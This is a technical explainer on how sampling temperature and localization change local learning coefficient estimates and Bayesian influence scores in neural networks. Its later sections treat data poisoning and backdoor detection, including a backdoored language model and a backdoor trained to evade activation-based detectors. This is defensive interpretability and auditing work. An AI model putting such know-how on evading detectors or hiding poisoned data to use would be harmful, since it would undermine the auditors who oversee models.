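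Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) found that SGLD estimates matched this formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also compared SGLD with a sampler that computes full gradients and corrects its own errors, and the two agreed almost exactly on small nonlinear networks. This comparison tests the sampler rather than the accuracy of the estimates, which Furman and Lau leave as an open question for nonlinear networks.

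Studies of language models use very different settings. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports that Watanabe's temperature becomes impractical for large n, because the gradient dominates the injected noise and the sampler needs tiny steps and much longer chains. The paper replaces n in the formula with the minibatch size of 100, which gives nβ = 100/log 100 ≈ 21.7. Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10, γ = 300 and chains of 100 steps for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

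At nβ = 10, the likelihood has the weight of ten examples. If the sample contained a million sequences, T would be 100,000. The checks on large deep linear networks used γ = 1 and between 100,000 and a million examples, so nβ was between about 8,700 and 72,000. These checks are good evidence that the estimator works at those settings, but almost no evidence that it works at the Pythia settings.

### What localization hides

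A quadratic loss shows how much the settings matter. Suppose that near w* the loss is L(w*) plus a term ½hx² for each direction, where x is the distance moved and h is the curvature. The localized posterior is then Gaussian, with precision nβh + γ in that direction. The average of x² is 1/(nβh + γ), so the average excess loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh / (nβh + γ)

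With γ = 0, every direction with positive curvature contributes 1/2, which matches the definition. With localization (γ > 0), a direction contributes more than 1/4 only if its curvature h is above γ/(nβ). This threshold is about 0.0002 for the CIFAR-10 measurement and 30 for Pythia-6.9B.

| Curvature h | nβ = 4,620, γ = 1 | nβ = 21.7, γ = 300 | nβ = 10, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.489 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
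| 1 | 0.500 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.250 |
| 150 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.417 |

If every curvature is far below the threshold, the estimate is close to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, or one sixtieth of the sum at the Pythia settings. The LLC is not supposed to depend on curvature, but an estimate in this regime depends almost entirely on it. Real losses are not quadratic, so this does not prove that published language-model estimates are curvature measurements, but researchers have to rule that out before calling them LLCs.

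The form of tempering matters here too. The estimator keeps γ fixed when β changes. Under full tempering, γ would scale in proportion to β, so γ/(nβ) would stay constant and a quadratic loss would give the same estimate at every temperature. A sweep that holds γ/(nβ) constant is therefore a useful addition to the usual sweep, because any remaining change in the estimate must come from the loss not being quadratic.

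Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, measured one trained network repeatedly, changing only γ and the sampler's step size, and their estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They concluded that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult and that comparisons between networks need identical settings. They prefer to keep the sampler local by raising nβ, and to add the pull from γ only if that fails. Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss, and they recommend values between 1 and 10 for problematic runs.

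One reason to accept some localization anyway is that a warm sampler can move to a different solution without it. If that solution has a lower loss than w*, the LLC estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

### Temperature as resolution

Temperature changes the estimate even without localization. For example, the one-parameter loss 0.01w² + w⁴ has a true LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term is larger very close to zero. Further out, the quartic term is larger, and the loss looks like one with an LLC of 1/4. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001.

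Samples have an excess loss of roughly 1/(nβ). If nβ is far below 10,000, they lie mostly where w⁴ dominates, and the estimate is near 1/4. If nβ is far above 10,000, they stay where 0.01w² dominates, and the estimate is near 1/2. Numerical integration gives these values with γ = 0:

| nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 0.266 |
| 4,620 | 0.339 |
| 10,000 | 0.367 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.493 |

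Each of these estimates correctly describes the loss at its own scale, and none results from sampling error. At nβ = 10, the shallow quadratic term is too small to affect where the samples go. Adding the pull of γ = 300 at that temperature would reduce the estimate further, to less than 0.001.

One proposed correction is to compute the estimate at several temperatures, plot it against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolate to zero, which corresponds to infinite nβ. Cullen and colleagues derive this from how the multiplicity m biases the estimate. For the loss above, a line through the values at nβ = 10 and 100 extrapolates to 0.28. The correction removes a bias of a known form, but it cannot reveal structure that doesn't affect the estimate at any of the chosen temperatures.

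Chen and Murfet proved a related result for language data. They put the probabilities of continuations given contexts in a table and apply singular value decomposition, which expresses the table as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, which they call modes. In the simplest case, a mode is a pair of tokens that occur only with each other. Its strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with a probability of one in a million has a strength of 0.001. Dropping the modes weaker than some cutoff gives a coarser version of the data.

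The theorem compares two estimates that use the same starting point and the same injected noise, one based on the real data and one on the coarser version. With a constant step size and enough data, their difference is very likely to be below

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

apart from error terms that can be made as small as one likes. Here A limits how much dropping the weak modes changes the gradient of the loss, and B limits how much it changes the loss itself. Q and M limit how quickly the loss and its gradient vary as the parameters move.

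Since nβ multiplies both parts of the bound, A and B can be larger in a warmer posterior for the same difference, which means more modes can be dropped. Chen and Murfet conclude that β acts as a resolution dial, with rarer token pairs starting to count towards the estimate as β rises. In the one-parameter example, the term 0.01w² corresponds to a rare pair.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

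- The limits A and B must hold everywhere the sampler goes. Chen and Murfet argue that this is plausible but leave tighter values for modern transformers to future work.
- The chains must stay in a bounded region where the model never gives any continuation a probability close to zero.
- The minibatches must be large, although in practice they are small. The paper calls this a weakness of its treatment.
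- nβM must be below γ, and the step size must be small enough.

At the Pythia settings, the last condition requires M to be below 30. M is at least as large as the highest curvature in the region. Chen and Murfet found no curvature estimates for large transformers, but they cite a value of about 150 for a trained ResNet with only 270,000 parameters, so the condition might well fail.

If the theorem's condition held, every curvature h would be below γ/(nβ), so in the quadratic approximation every direction would contribute less than half its proper value. The theorem applies only where, in every direction, localization constrains the samples more than the loss does. It therefore gives stronger support to the claim that warm estimates miss fine structure than to the claim that they equal the LLC of a coarser dataset. The bound limits what a warm measurement can detect. It does not prove that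 a colder one will detect more, although the one-parameter example shows that this can happen.

The idea of a coarser dataset may still explain why complexity estimates usually look sensible for language models stopped partway through training. The definition requires w* to be a local minimum, and such a model almost certainly isn't at one. Chen and Murfet suggest that the model may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns it has already learned, which is roughly the loss that a warm sampler responds to.

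For safety, the limited resolution matters most for rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one sequence in a million, and some direction in parameter space affects only that behaviour. The curvature of the average loss in that direction is a millionth of the curvature on those sequences. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the curvature on those sequences would have to be 30 million for the direction to contribute half its full value. At the CIFAR-10 settings, about 220 would be enough. A warm complexity estimate that stays the same after fine-tuning is therefore no evidence against the model having acquired a rarely triggered behaviour.

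### The trade-off between loss and complexity

So far the sampler has stayed near one solution. Temperature also decides how a posterior divides its probability among different solutions. Consider all the parameters around one solution with minimum loss L. Those with excess loss ε have weight exp(−nβε), and the volume within that tolerance grows as ε^λ. Adding up the weights gives a total proportional to exp(−nβL) × (nβ)^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the solution's free energy:

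F ≈ nβL + λ log(nβ)

The solution with the lower free energy F has more probability. The loss term in F grows in proportion to nβ, while the complexity term grows only with log(nβ). Cooling, which raises β, therefore favours solutions with lower loss even if they are more complex, and warming does the opposite. The estimator of λ comes from the same formula, because the derivative of F with respect to nβ is the average loss, L + λ/(nβ).

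A simple solution might have loss 0.32 and λ = 10, while a complex one has loss 0.30 and λ = 50. The complex solution's loss term is lower by 0.02nβ, and its complexity term is higher by 40 log(nβ). These differences are equal at nβ ≈ 19,800, which is T ≈ 2.5 with 50,000 examples.

At Watanabe's temperature, T = 10.8, which is the standard choice for measuring complexity, the simple solution's free energy is lower by about 245, so it is e^245 times as probable as the complex one. At T = 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the complex solution is favoured instead, with a free energy lower by about 567. A sampler started at the complex solution at T = 10.8 would eventually move to the simple one if nothing held it back.

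The formula omits constants, such as the prior probability of each region, but they matter little here. If they made the simple solution e^10 (about 22,000) times as probable, the crossing point would move only from 19,800 to about 20,300. The approximation needs a large nβ, so it is much less reliable at nβ = 10.

Cullen and colleagues used this trade-off to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations to add numbers modulo a prime p. In their account, the network moves from a memorising solution with high LLC to a generalising one with low LLC. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, even though they computed it from training data alone. It is a separate question whether gradient descent favours low-LLC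 solutions the way a posterior does.

The same experiment gives some evidence that the estimate was not just measuring curvature. The total curvature followed the estimate closely until generalisation was complete, but then rose while the estimate kept falling. The team also derived a theoretical LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a generic generalising network with K hidden units. The final estimates increased linearly with both K and p, as predicted. Because γ strongly affects the estimates, this linear pattern is better evidence than a match with any particular value.

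### Estimating complexity from variance

The usual estimator subtracts L(w*), which is a problem during training, when w* is not at a minimum. The free energy offers a way around this. Its first derivative with respect to nβ is the average loss, so its second is minus the variance of the loss, by the identity in the last section. Since the second derivative of λ log(nβ) is −λ/(nβ)²,

λ ≈ (nβ)² Var(L)

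Toru Imai proposed this version in 2019. It does not require knowing the minimum loss, because adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance.

However, minibatches add variance. Two evaluations of the same network on different minibatches give different losses, and the formula multiplies that noise by (nβ)². *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) corrects for this by evaluating every sampled network on several fresh minibatches. It uses the spread among evaluations of the same network to estimate the noise, then subtracts that from the raw variance. The resulting estimator is called the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE).

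On a loss of w² with artificial noise at nβ = 10,000, the correct estimate given the sampler's step size was 0.55. Raw variance gave 6.83 and SIVE gave 0.58. Cai used 64 evaluations with a noise standard deviation of 0.002, so the noise should add 10,000² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the raw variance estimate, which accounts for nearly all of its error.

Cai then followed five small networks through 100 epochs of training on MNIST:

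| Epoch | Raw variance estimate | Share from minibatch noise | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

In all five networks, raw variance fell throughout, while SIVE reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%. Without the correction, a researcher would have concluded that complexity was still falling late in training.

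Cai repeated the measurement at four localization scales, and the early fall and late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and scale. This is good evidence that the turning point does not depend on one choice of localization, but the check did not vary temperature. The pattern did depend on which loss the estimator used as its reference. The usual estimator, which uses each checkpoint's own loss, gave −3,161 at epoch 1, then 253 and 373. With the lowest loss on the sampler's path as the reference, the estimate fell from 235 to 117 and then to 91.

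The turning point may also not reflect complexity. When the loss is linear with a nonzero slope, the variance estimate is positive even though the loss has no minimum and no curvature. In the MNIST networks, removing the part of the loss that varied linearly with the parameters made the pattern disappear. Cai therefore treats SIVE during training as a diagnostic tied to one localization scale rather than as an estimate of the LLC.

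### Predicting the effect of a temperature change

The variance has another use, because the last section's identity for the loss extends to any quantity f that depends on the parameters:

dE[f]/dβ = Cov(f, log-likelihood)

where both the average and the covariance are over the tempered posterior. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, builds a framework on this general form, which is exact and does not need large amounts of data.

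Applied to the loss itself, the identity shows how fast the usual LLC estimate changes with temperature. With γ held fixed,

dλ̂ / d log(nβ) = nβ(E[L] − L(w*)) − (nβ)² Var(L)

The right-hand side is the usual estimate minus the variance estimate. If the two differ on the same samples, the measured complexity is changing with temperature, and the gap gives the rate. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ at nβ = 10,000, the usual estimate is 0.367 and the variance estimate is 0.328. The gap of 0.039 implies that reducing nβ to 4,620 will lower the usual estimate by about 0.030. The actual decrease is 0.028.

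Researchers could run this check without further sampling if they first remove the minibatch noise. Passing it is only weak reassurance. In the same example, the gap at nβ = 10 is about 0.003, so the estimate looks stable, but it is barely half the true LLC. A flat stretch shows only that the estimate is stable at nearby temperatures, and finer structure may still appear at much colder ones.

Plummer also looks for temperatures at which a model's structure changes quickly, using peaks in the susceptibility, β Var(f). The identity implies that E[f] can change no faster than the square root of the product of Var(f) and the variance of the log-likelihood, so a rapid change requires large fluctuations in f, the log-likelihood, or both.

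Plummer used HMC to sample a mixture of two Gaussians, a regression with a low-rank coefficient matrix, and a network with ten hidden units, each over a wide range of β. In all three, the susceptibility peaked where the posterior moved between two kinds of solution. In the regression, for instance, it peaked near the temperature at which the matrix's rank fell by one. These are small illustrative models, and a similar sweep for a language model would take a great deal of compute.

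In the network, cooling reduced the effective number of active hidden units, whereas in the free-energy formula it favours complex solutions. These results are compatible because they use different measures of complexity. In a warm posterior, units that the data barely constrain drift freely and so count as active. The LLC counts only directions that the data constrain, so the same freedom lowers it. Saying that a network "gets simpler" as the temperature changes is therefore unclear without naming the measure.

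### Which comparisons survive a temperature sweep

The absolute value of an LLC estimate depends on the temperature and on localization. The estimate for a single parameter nearly doubled between nβ = 10 and nβ = 1,000,000 with perfect sampling, and localization can change estimates by orders of magnitude. A published LLC of 200, for example, cannot be interpreted without nβ and the localization strength γ.

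Orderings between networks, and turning points during training, can survive. In the quadratic approximation, suppose that two networks have their curvatures ranked from largest to smallest and that the first network's is at least as large at every rank. Then its estimate is at least as high at every temperature and every localization strength. When the curvatures cross, the ordering can reverse:

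| Network | nβ = 10, γ = 300 | nβ = 4,620, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 directions with h = 1 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 10 directions with h = 1,000 | 4.9 | 5 |

The network with ten steep directions looks three times as complex as the other at the Pythia settings, but one tenth as complex at the CIFAR-10 settings. The CIFAR-10 result is correct. A ranking of networks by complexity therefore needs its own test, and so do turning points, because the mix of steep and shallow directions may change as a network trains.

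Few studies report such tests. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* recommends the smallest γ that keeps the sampler from escaping and the largest β that works, up to 1/log n. These rules favour resolution but still produce only one setting. Chen and Murfet noted in 2025 that researchers had little studied the effect of varying β on transformers, except to select settings. In November 2026, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* still chose nβ, γ and the step size by searching for a combination that gave healthy sampling at every selected checkpoint, and left the robustness of this procedure to future work.

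Some teams instead calibrate on deep linear networks, whose LLC is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed down its sampler settings by matching LLC estimates to the known values, and swept the inverse temperature from 10 to 10,000 in its toy-model experiments. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark of such networks, including solutions whose LLC need not be the lowest possible. Comparing estimates with known values is a much better test of a sampler than checking for a smooth loss curve. But it can't show which resolution suits a language model, because that depends on how rare the patterns of interest are.

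A reasonable minimum standard for comparing the complexity of networks is to use the same nβ and γ for all of them, then repeat the comparison with nβ at least ten times higher and ten times lower. If the networks keep the same order, the choice of temperature is unlikely to explain that order within the range tested. If the order reverses, which network is more complex depends on the scale at which complexity is measured, so a single number cannot rank them.

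## How temperature changes measured data influence

An auditor who finds a troubling behaviour in a network also wants to know which training examples produced it. Retraining the network without each example in turn would answer this directly, but it would require one training run per example. Influence methods estimate the answer from a single trained network. Some newer ones sample from the same localized posterior as the LLC estimator, so they also depend on nβ and γ. Temperature can change the sign of an influence score as well as its size, so the same example can appear to strengthen a behaviour at one temperature and weaken it at another.

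### Classical influence functions

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to find the data points that matter most in a regression. They give training example i a weight of 1 + h instead of 1 and work out how the trained parameters respond to a small h. Setting h = −1 would remove the example.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i, and let H be the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of second derivatives that contains the curvatures. At the trained parameters, the gradient of the total loss is zero. The extra weight adds hgᵢ to it, and moving the parameters by a small step Δ adds nHΔ. At the new minimum these two changes must cancel, so

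Δ = −h (nH)⁻¹ gᵢ

Now take any quantity f with gradient g_f, such as the loss on a test question. Its rate of change with h is

influence = −g_f′ (nH)⁻¹ gᵢ

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number. If the influence is negative, extra weight on the example lowers the test loss, and the example helps.

This formula divides by the curvature in every direction, which fails for neural networks because some directions have no curvature. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab and fits the data best when ab = 1. All points on the curve ab = 1 fit equally well, so the curvature along it is zero and H has no inverse. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant δ to every curvature by replacing H with H + δI.

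The Hessian of a large network is also far too big to store. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. This makes the calculation feasible but introduces errors that more data cannot remove.

### From a derivative to a covariance

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) avoids the inverse by asking how the average of f over a posterior responds to the weight on an example. The identity that Plummer uses already gives the response to β, which changes the weight of every example at once. Raising only example i's weight to 1 + h multiplies the tempered posterior by exp(−βhℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. The same algebra then gives, at h = 0,

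dE_h[f]/dh = −β Cov(f, ℓᵢ)

where E_h is the average over the reweighted posterior. The BIF is this covariance with a minus sign and without the factor β. When f is the loss on a test question, a positive covariance means that the example helps.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapt this idea to a single trained network by localizing the posterior around it. They run SGLD, record the loss of every sampled network on every example of interest, and compute the covariances between these losses. They often divide each covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations to get a correlation, so that examples with highly variable losses don't dominate the ranking.

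The BIFs of all the training examples on f add up to the rate at which the average of f changes with β.

### Why the sign can change

In the last section's quadratic approximation, the localized posterior has covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹. If f and ℓᵢ are roughly linear over the region that the samples cover, then

Cov(f, ℓᵢ) ≈ g_f′ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ gᵢ

Factoring out 1/(nβ) leaves g_f′(H + δI)⁻¹gᵢ, a classical influence function with damping δ = γ/(nβ). The same ratio set the curvature threshold for complexity estimates.

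When nβ is small enough that γ/(nβ) is much larger than every curvature, all directions get the same weight and the covariance is proportional to g_f′gᵢ, which is plain gradient similarity. When γ/(nβ) is much smaller than every curvature, the result approaches the undamped influence function, which gives low-curvature directions the most weight.

To see how this can reverse a sign, suppose that the gradients of a training example and a test question overlap in two directions. In a steep direction with curvature 100, the product of the two gradients is +5. In a shallow direction with curvature 0.1, it is −1. With γ = 300, the covariance is 5/(100nβ + 300) − 1/(0.1nβ + 300):

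| nβ | γ/(nβ) | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | +0.0125 | −0.0033 | +0.0092 |
| 10 | 30 | +0.0038 | −0.0033 | +0.0005 |
| 100 | 3 | +0.0005 | −0.0032 | −0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | +0.00005 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |

The training example helps at nβ = 10 and harms at nβ = 1,000, although the network and the data are the same and there is no sampling error. This change requires gradients that have the same sign in some directions and opposite signs in others, because if their signs match in every direction, the approximate covariance is positive at every temperature.

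The covariance changes sign at nβ ≈ 12.1, where it is zero even though the two losses depend on the same parameters. So a score near zero at one temperature is weak evidence that two examples are unrelated.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a small transformer on modular addition and modular division, with separate vocabularies to encourage separate mechanisms. If the two tasks use separate weights, those weights vary independently in the posterior, so the covariance between tasks should be zero at any temperature. The measured covariances between tasks were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. Repeating this measurement at several temperatures would help to distinguish separate mechanisms from effects that happen to cancel.

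An auditor can also get an early warning of a sign change from samples at one temperature. Plummer notes that higher derivatives with respect to β give higher-order cumulants, which extend the covariance to more than two quantities. The covariance of f and ℓᵢ changes with β at the rate

E[ (f − E[f]) (ℓᵢ − E[ℓᵢ]) (log-likelihood − E[log-likelihood]) ]

In the example above, the value and slope at nβ = 10 predict a sign change at about 11.8, close to the true 12.1. But this estimate needs more samples than a covariance does, and it is reliable only for nearby temperatures.

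### Retraining tests

Kreer and colleagues tested whether the BIF predicts how changing the training data affects test losses. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and estimated how its training images influenced the loss on each of 10,000 test images. They then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the data. For each network, they added up the influence scores of the images in its subset to predict its test losses, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The average of these correlations is the linear datamodelling score (LDS).

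The BIF performed about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both outperformed plain gradient similarity. The methods gave similar scores within each of five random seeds, but the scores varied substantially between seeds. The team concluded that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions miss part of an example's real effect.

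These experiments used very warm posteriors. Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single setting, partly because the effective dataset size for ordinary training may not be n. Dividing the number of training examples by nβ gives the temperature:

| Experiment | Training examples | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image comparisons on ImageNet | About 1.28 million | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | About 128,000 |
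| Retraining on CIFAR-10 | 47,500 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | About 240 |
| Fine-tuning Pythia-14M | 4,096 | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | About 5 |

The temperatures T in these experiments differ by a factor of about 25,000, but the damping ratios γ/(nβ) differ only by a factor of two. In the quadratic approximation, an influence ranking depends on γ and nβ only through this ratio, so we can infer little from T alone about which directions a measurement emphasises.

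The team also varied the settings on CIFAR-10, with nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. T ranged from about 16 to 475, and the damping ratio from about 0.3 to 1,000. When they discarded the first 100 steps of each chain, the LDS was stable wherever the sampler converged. This is good evidence that the overall quality of the predictions did not depend on one particular temperature. However, the LDS combines scores for thousands of images, so many individual signs could change without changing it much. Even the coldest setting was much warmer than the ordinary posterior.

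The BIF did worse on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned it 100 times on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and predicted the loss on 256 others. The BIF had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The BIF's score was sensitive to the sampler settings, and 0.110 was the best score from a wide search over them.

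Too much damping alone is unlikely to explain the BIF's lower score. In the quadratic approximation, a heavily damped BIF should rank examples much as gradient similarity does, yet the BIF scored little more than half as high. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods for language models and expect better methods to close it. The gap may also exist because they sampled only the attention weights, so the BIF could not measure influence through the rest of the network.

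An auditor would find it harder to choose settings for a large model, because finding the best ones here took 100 fine-tuning runs. Anyone with enough compute to repeat that on a large model would have much less need for an influence estimate. For larger models in the Pythia family, the team compared the BIF and EK-FAC only on speed, not accuracy, and the BIF was about 100 times faster on the largest. The team also used both methods on Pythia-2.8B to find which of 400 training sequences had influenced a reply about an assistant's objective function, but neither gave results that a person could readily interpret.

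The BIF was more interpretable for pairs of individual tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked words to their translations and numerals to their spellings. These links are plausible, but they do not show that removing one token from the training data would change the model's predictions for the other.

### Lemons and oranges

On ImageNet, the BIF and EK-FAC sometimes gave opposite results on whether an example helped or harmed. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF but harmful according to EK-FAC. A similar reversal occurred for another of the four query images that Kreer and colleagues show.

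They suggest that both methods may be right, but at different resolutions. Training on oranges could help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. A coarse measurement would mainly show the first effect and a fine one the second. The worked example has the same structure if the steep direction separates fruit from other objects and the shallow one separates lemons from oranges.

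The hypothesis also fits the small number of images that received strongly harmful BIF scores. The lowest BIF scores were typically about a tenth as large in magnitude as the highest, whereas EK-FAC's highest and lowest scores often had similar magnitudes. A warm posterior could produce this pattern if harm comes mostly from fine distinctions. Chen and Murfet's theorem makes this plausible because it limits how much weak patterns in the data can affect a warm estimate, but it does not cover these image classifiers.

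Adam and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that the BIF's correlations for an ImageNet classifier separated animals from objects early in training and distinguished narrower groups, such as dogs, only later. This suggests that the network learns coarse distinctions first, but they compared stages of training rather than temperatures.

The disagreement could also come from errors in either approximation. EK-FAC replaces the true Hessian with a simplified one, and SGLD may sample the wrong distribution. Two experiments would help settle the question. Researchers could cool the posterior and check whether oranges become harmful to lemons, as the hypothesis predicts. They could also run EK-FAC with damping of about 100, close to the BIF's ratio on ImageNet, and check whether oranges become helpful. The second experiment needs no posterior sampling, so it would show whether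 damping alone can reverse the sign.

### Susceptibilities and the choice of training data

A susceptibility measures the response to a shift in the whole data distribution instead of a change in one example's weight. Let h set the size of the shift and let L_h be the average loss on the shifted data. The posterior is proportional to exp(−nβL_h) times the localizing term, so the derivation of the BIF carries over:

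(1/nβ) dE_h[f]/dh = −Cov(f, dL_h/dh)

The left-hand side is the susceptibility of f. If the shift replaces a small share of the data with text from a new source, dL_h/dh is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old data. If the new source is a single example, the susceptibility is that example's BIF minus the average BIF of the old data.

Researchers often choose f to be the change in loss when only one component of the network varies, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. This lets them see which parts of the network respond to which data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes one such number per head for 780,000 tokens in context.

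In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities in reverse to choose data that would push training towards a desired solution. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data contained no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. They later tested the networks on the omitted sequences to see which rule each had learned.

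A posterior favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, so Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences and compared networks that had learned each rule. Extra weight on "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should have made the nesting rule more complex. Extra weight on "almost equal" sequences, whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, should have done the same to the counting rule.

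They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. Accuracy on the omitted sequences is near 1 for a network that checks nesting and near 0 for one that counts:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes moved training in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting rule. However, the "almost equal" data was supposed to work by raising the LLC of the counting rule, and it instead lowered the LLC of both solutions. The nesting rule still gained because its LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a linear approximation. The retraining results are strong evidence that the method found useful data, but weaker evidence that it worked for the predicted reason.

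The bracket experiment used nβ = 100 and γ = 500, which gives a damping ratio of 5 and, with 200,000 training sequences, a temperature of 2,000. The paper reports no temperature sweep, so it is unclear whether a colder posterior would have selected the same sequences or predicted the LLC changes correctly.

A later study, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, found a similar benefit with far less damping. It trained a transformer on grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would teach the network more about these paths. When retrained with more of these sparser grids, the network learned to produce connected paths sooner, and it learned more slowly with denser ones.

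This experiment used nβ = 50 and γ = 0.5, for a damping ratio of 0.01. The team also tried a plain product of gradients, which is the kind of quantity a very warm posterior gives. It ordered the grids consistently by density, but it was a less clear guide because it changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths. This suggests that the curvature weighting helped, though the two measures differed in other ways and the team did not systematically vary the sampler settings.

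### Detecting anomalous inputs

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the BIF to flag inputs that a network handles in an unusual way. Its main test is detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. The defender has the network and a small set of trusted inputs but does not know the trigger.

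For each new input, the method uses the network's own answer as the label and records how the loss varies across sampled networks. It then correlates these losses with the losses on the trusted inputs. A normal input should share mechanisms with some trusted inputs and so correlate highly with them, while an input with the trigger should depend on other parameters and correlate weakly.

On images, the method's best version for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and rewards blocking attacks without losing accuracy on normal inputs.

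The team also tested a language model with a backdoor that activated whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Given one triggered and one normal input, the method gave the triggered one the more suspicious score 98.2% of the time. The best of four detectors based on the network's internal activations did so 76.1% of the time. The method also perfectly detected a backdoor trained to evade an activation-based detector. But that backdoor was not trained to evade influence measurements, so this result does not show that the method would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

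In an unusually broad temperature check, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried every combination of seven values of nβ from 10 to 10,000 and nine values of γ from 10 to 100,000 on one CIFAR-10 network with one type of backdoor. Detection was stable over large regions of this grid and strong whenever γ was above 1,000. Detection is probably less sensitive to temperature than attribution because it only requires normal inputs to have higher correlations with the trusted set than triggered inputs do. It doesn't require the right sign or rank for any particular pair of examples.

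The language-model results used nβ = 10 and γ = 50,000, which gives a damping ratio of 5,000. In the quadratic approximation, every direction with a curvature far below 5,000 has almost equal weight, and the correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between two gradients. None of the four competing detectors used gradients, so the comparison does not show whether posterior sampling improves on comparing gradients directly.

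Temperature also affects the team's explanation of why the method works. They argue that a backdoor mostly uses directions that are flat for normal inputs, since steep ones would damage normal performance. In a small image network, 90% of the gradient's squared length lay in 208 directions for normal inputs and 1,605 for triggered ones. A cold posterior gives flat directions more weight, which increases the variance of the triggered input's loss and can lower its correlation with the losses on normal inputs. In a very warm posterior this extra weight disappears, and detection has to rely on the gradients pointing in different directions.

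### What an auditor can conclude from one temperature

If an example ranks near the top for influence, its loss varies with the behaviour of interest across networks near the trained one, at the chosen nβ and γ. This is a good reason to inspect the example, but it does not establish that removing it would weaken the behaviour, especially in a language model, where the BIF's best retraining score was only 0.110.

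Dismissing an example because it ranks low is riskier. Suppose that, for a rare behaviour, a poisoned example has a gradient product of +1 in the shallow direction of the earlier table, and an ordinary example has one of +5 in the steep direction. The ordinary example's covariance with the behaviour is nearly four times as large as the poisoned example's at nβ = 1, but the poisoned example's is about 50 times as large at nβ = 1,000. In a large dataset, thousands of ordinary examples could rank above the poisoned one in a warm measurement. Finding no suspicious data at the top of a warm ranking is therefore weak evidence that the training data are clean.

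Claims that an example helps or harms need measurements at more than one temperature. A reasonable check is to repeat the measurement with γ/(nβ) ten times higher and ten times lower, and to rely only on signs that stay the same. The auditor should first compare independent chains at a single setting, because a sign that changes between chains reflects sampling noise. Changing nβ and γ together, with their ratio fixed, is also useful. In the quadratic approximation this leaves every correlation unchanged, so a large change in the correlations would mean that the approximation or the sampler has failed.

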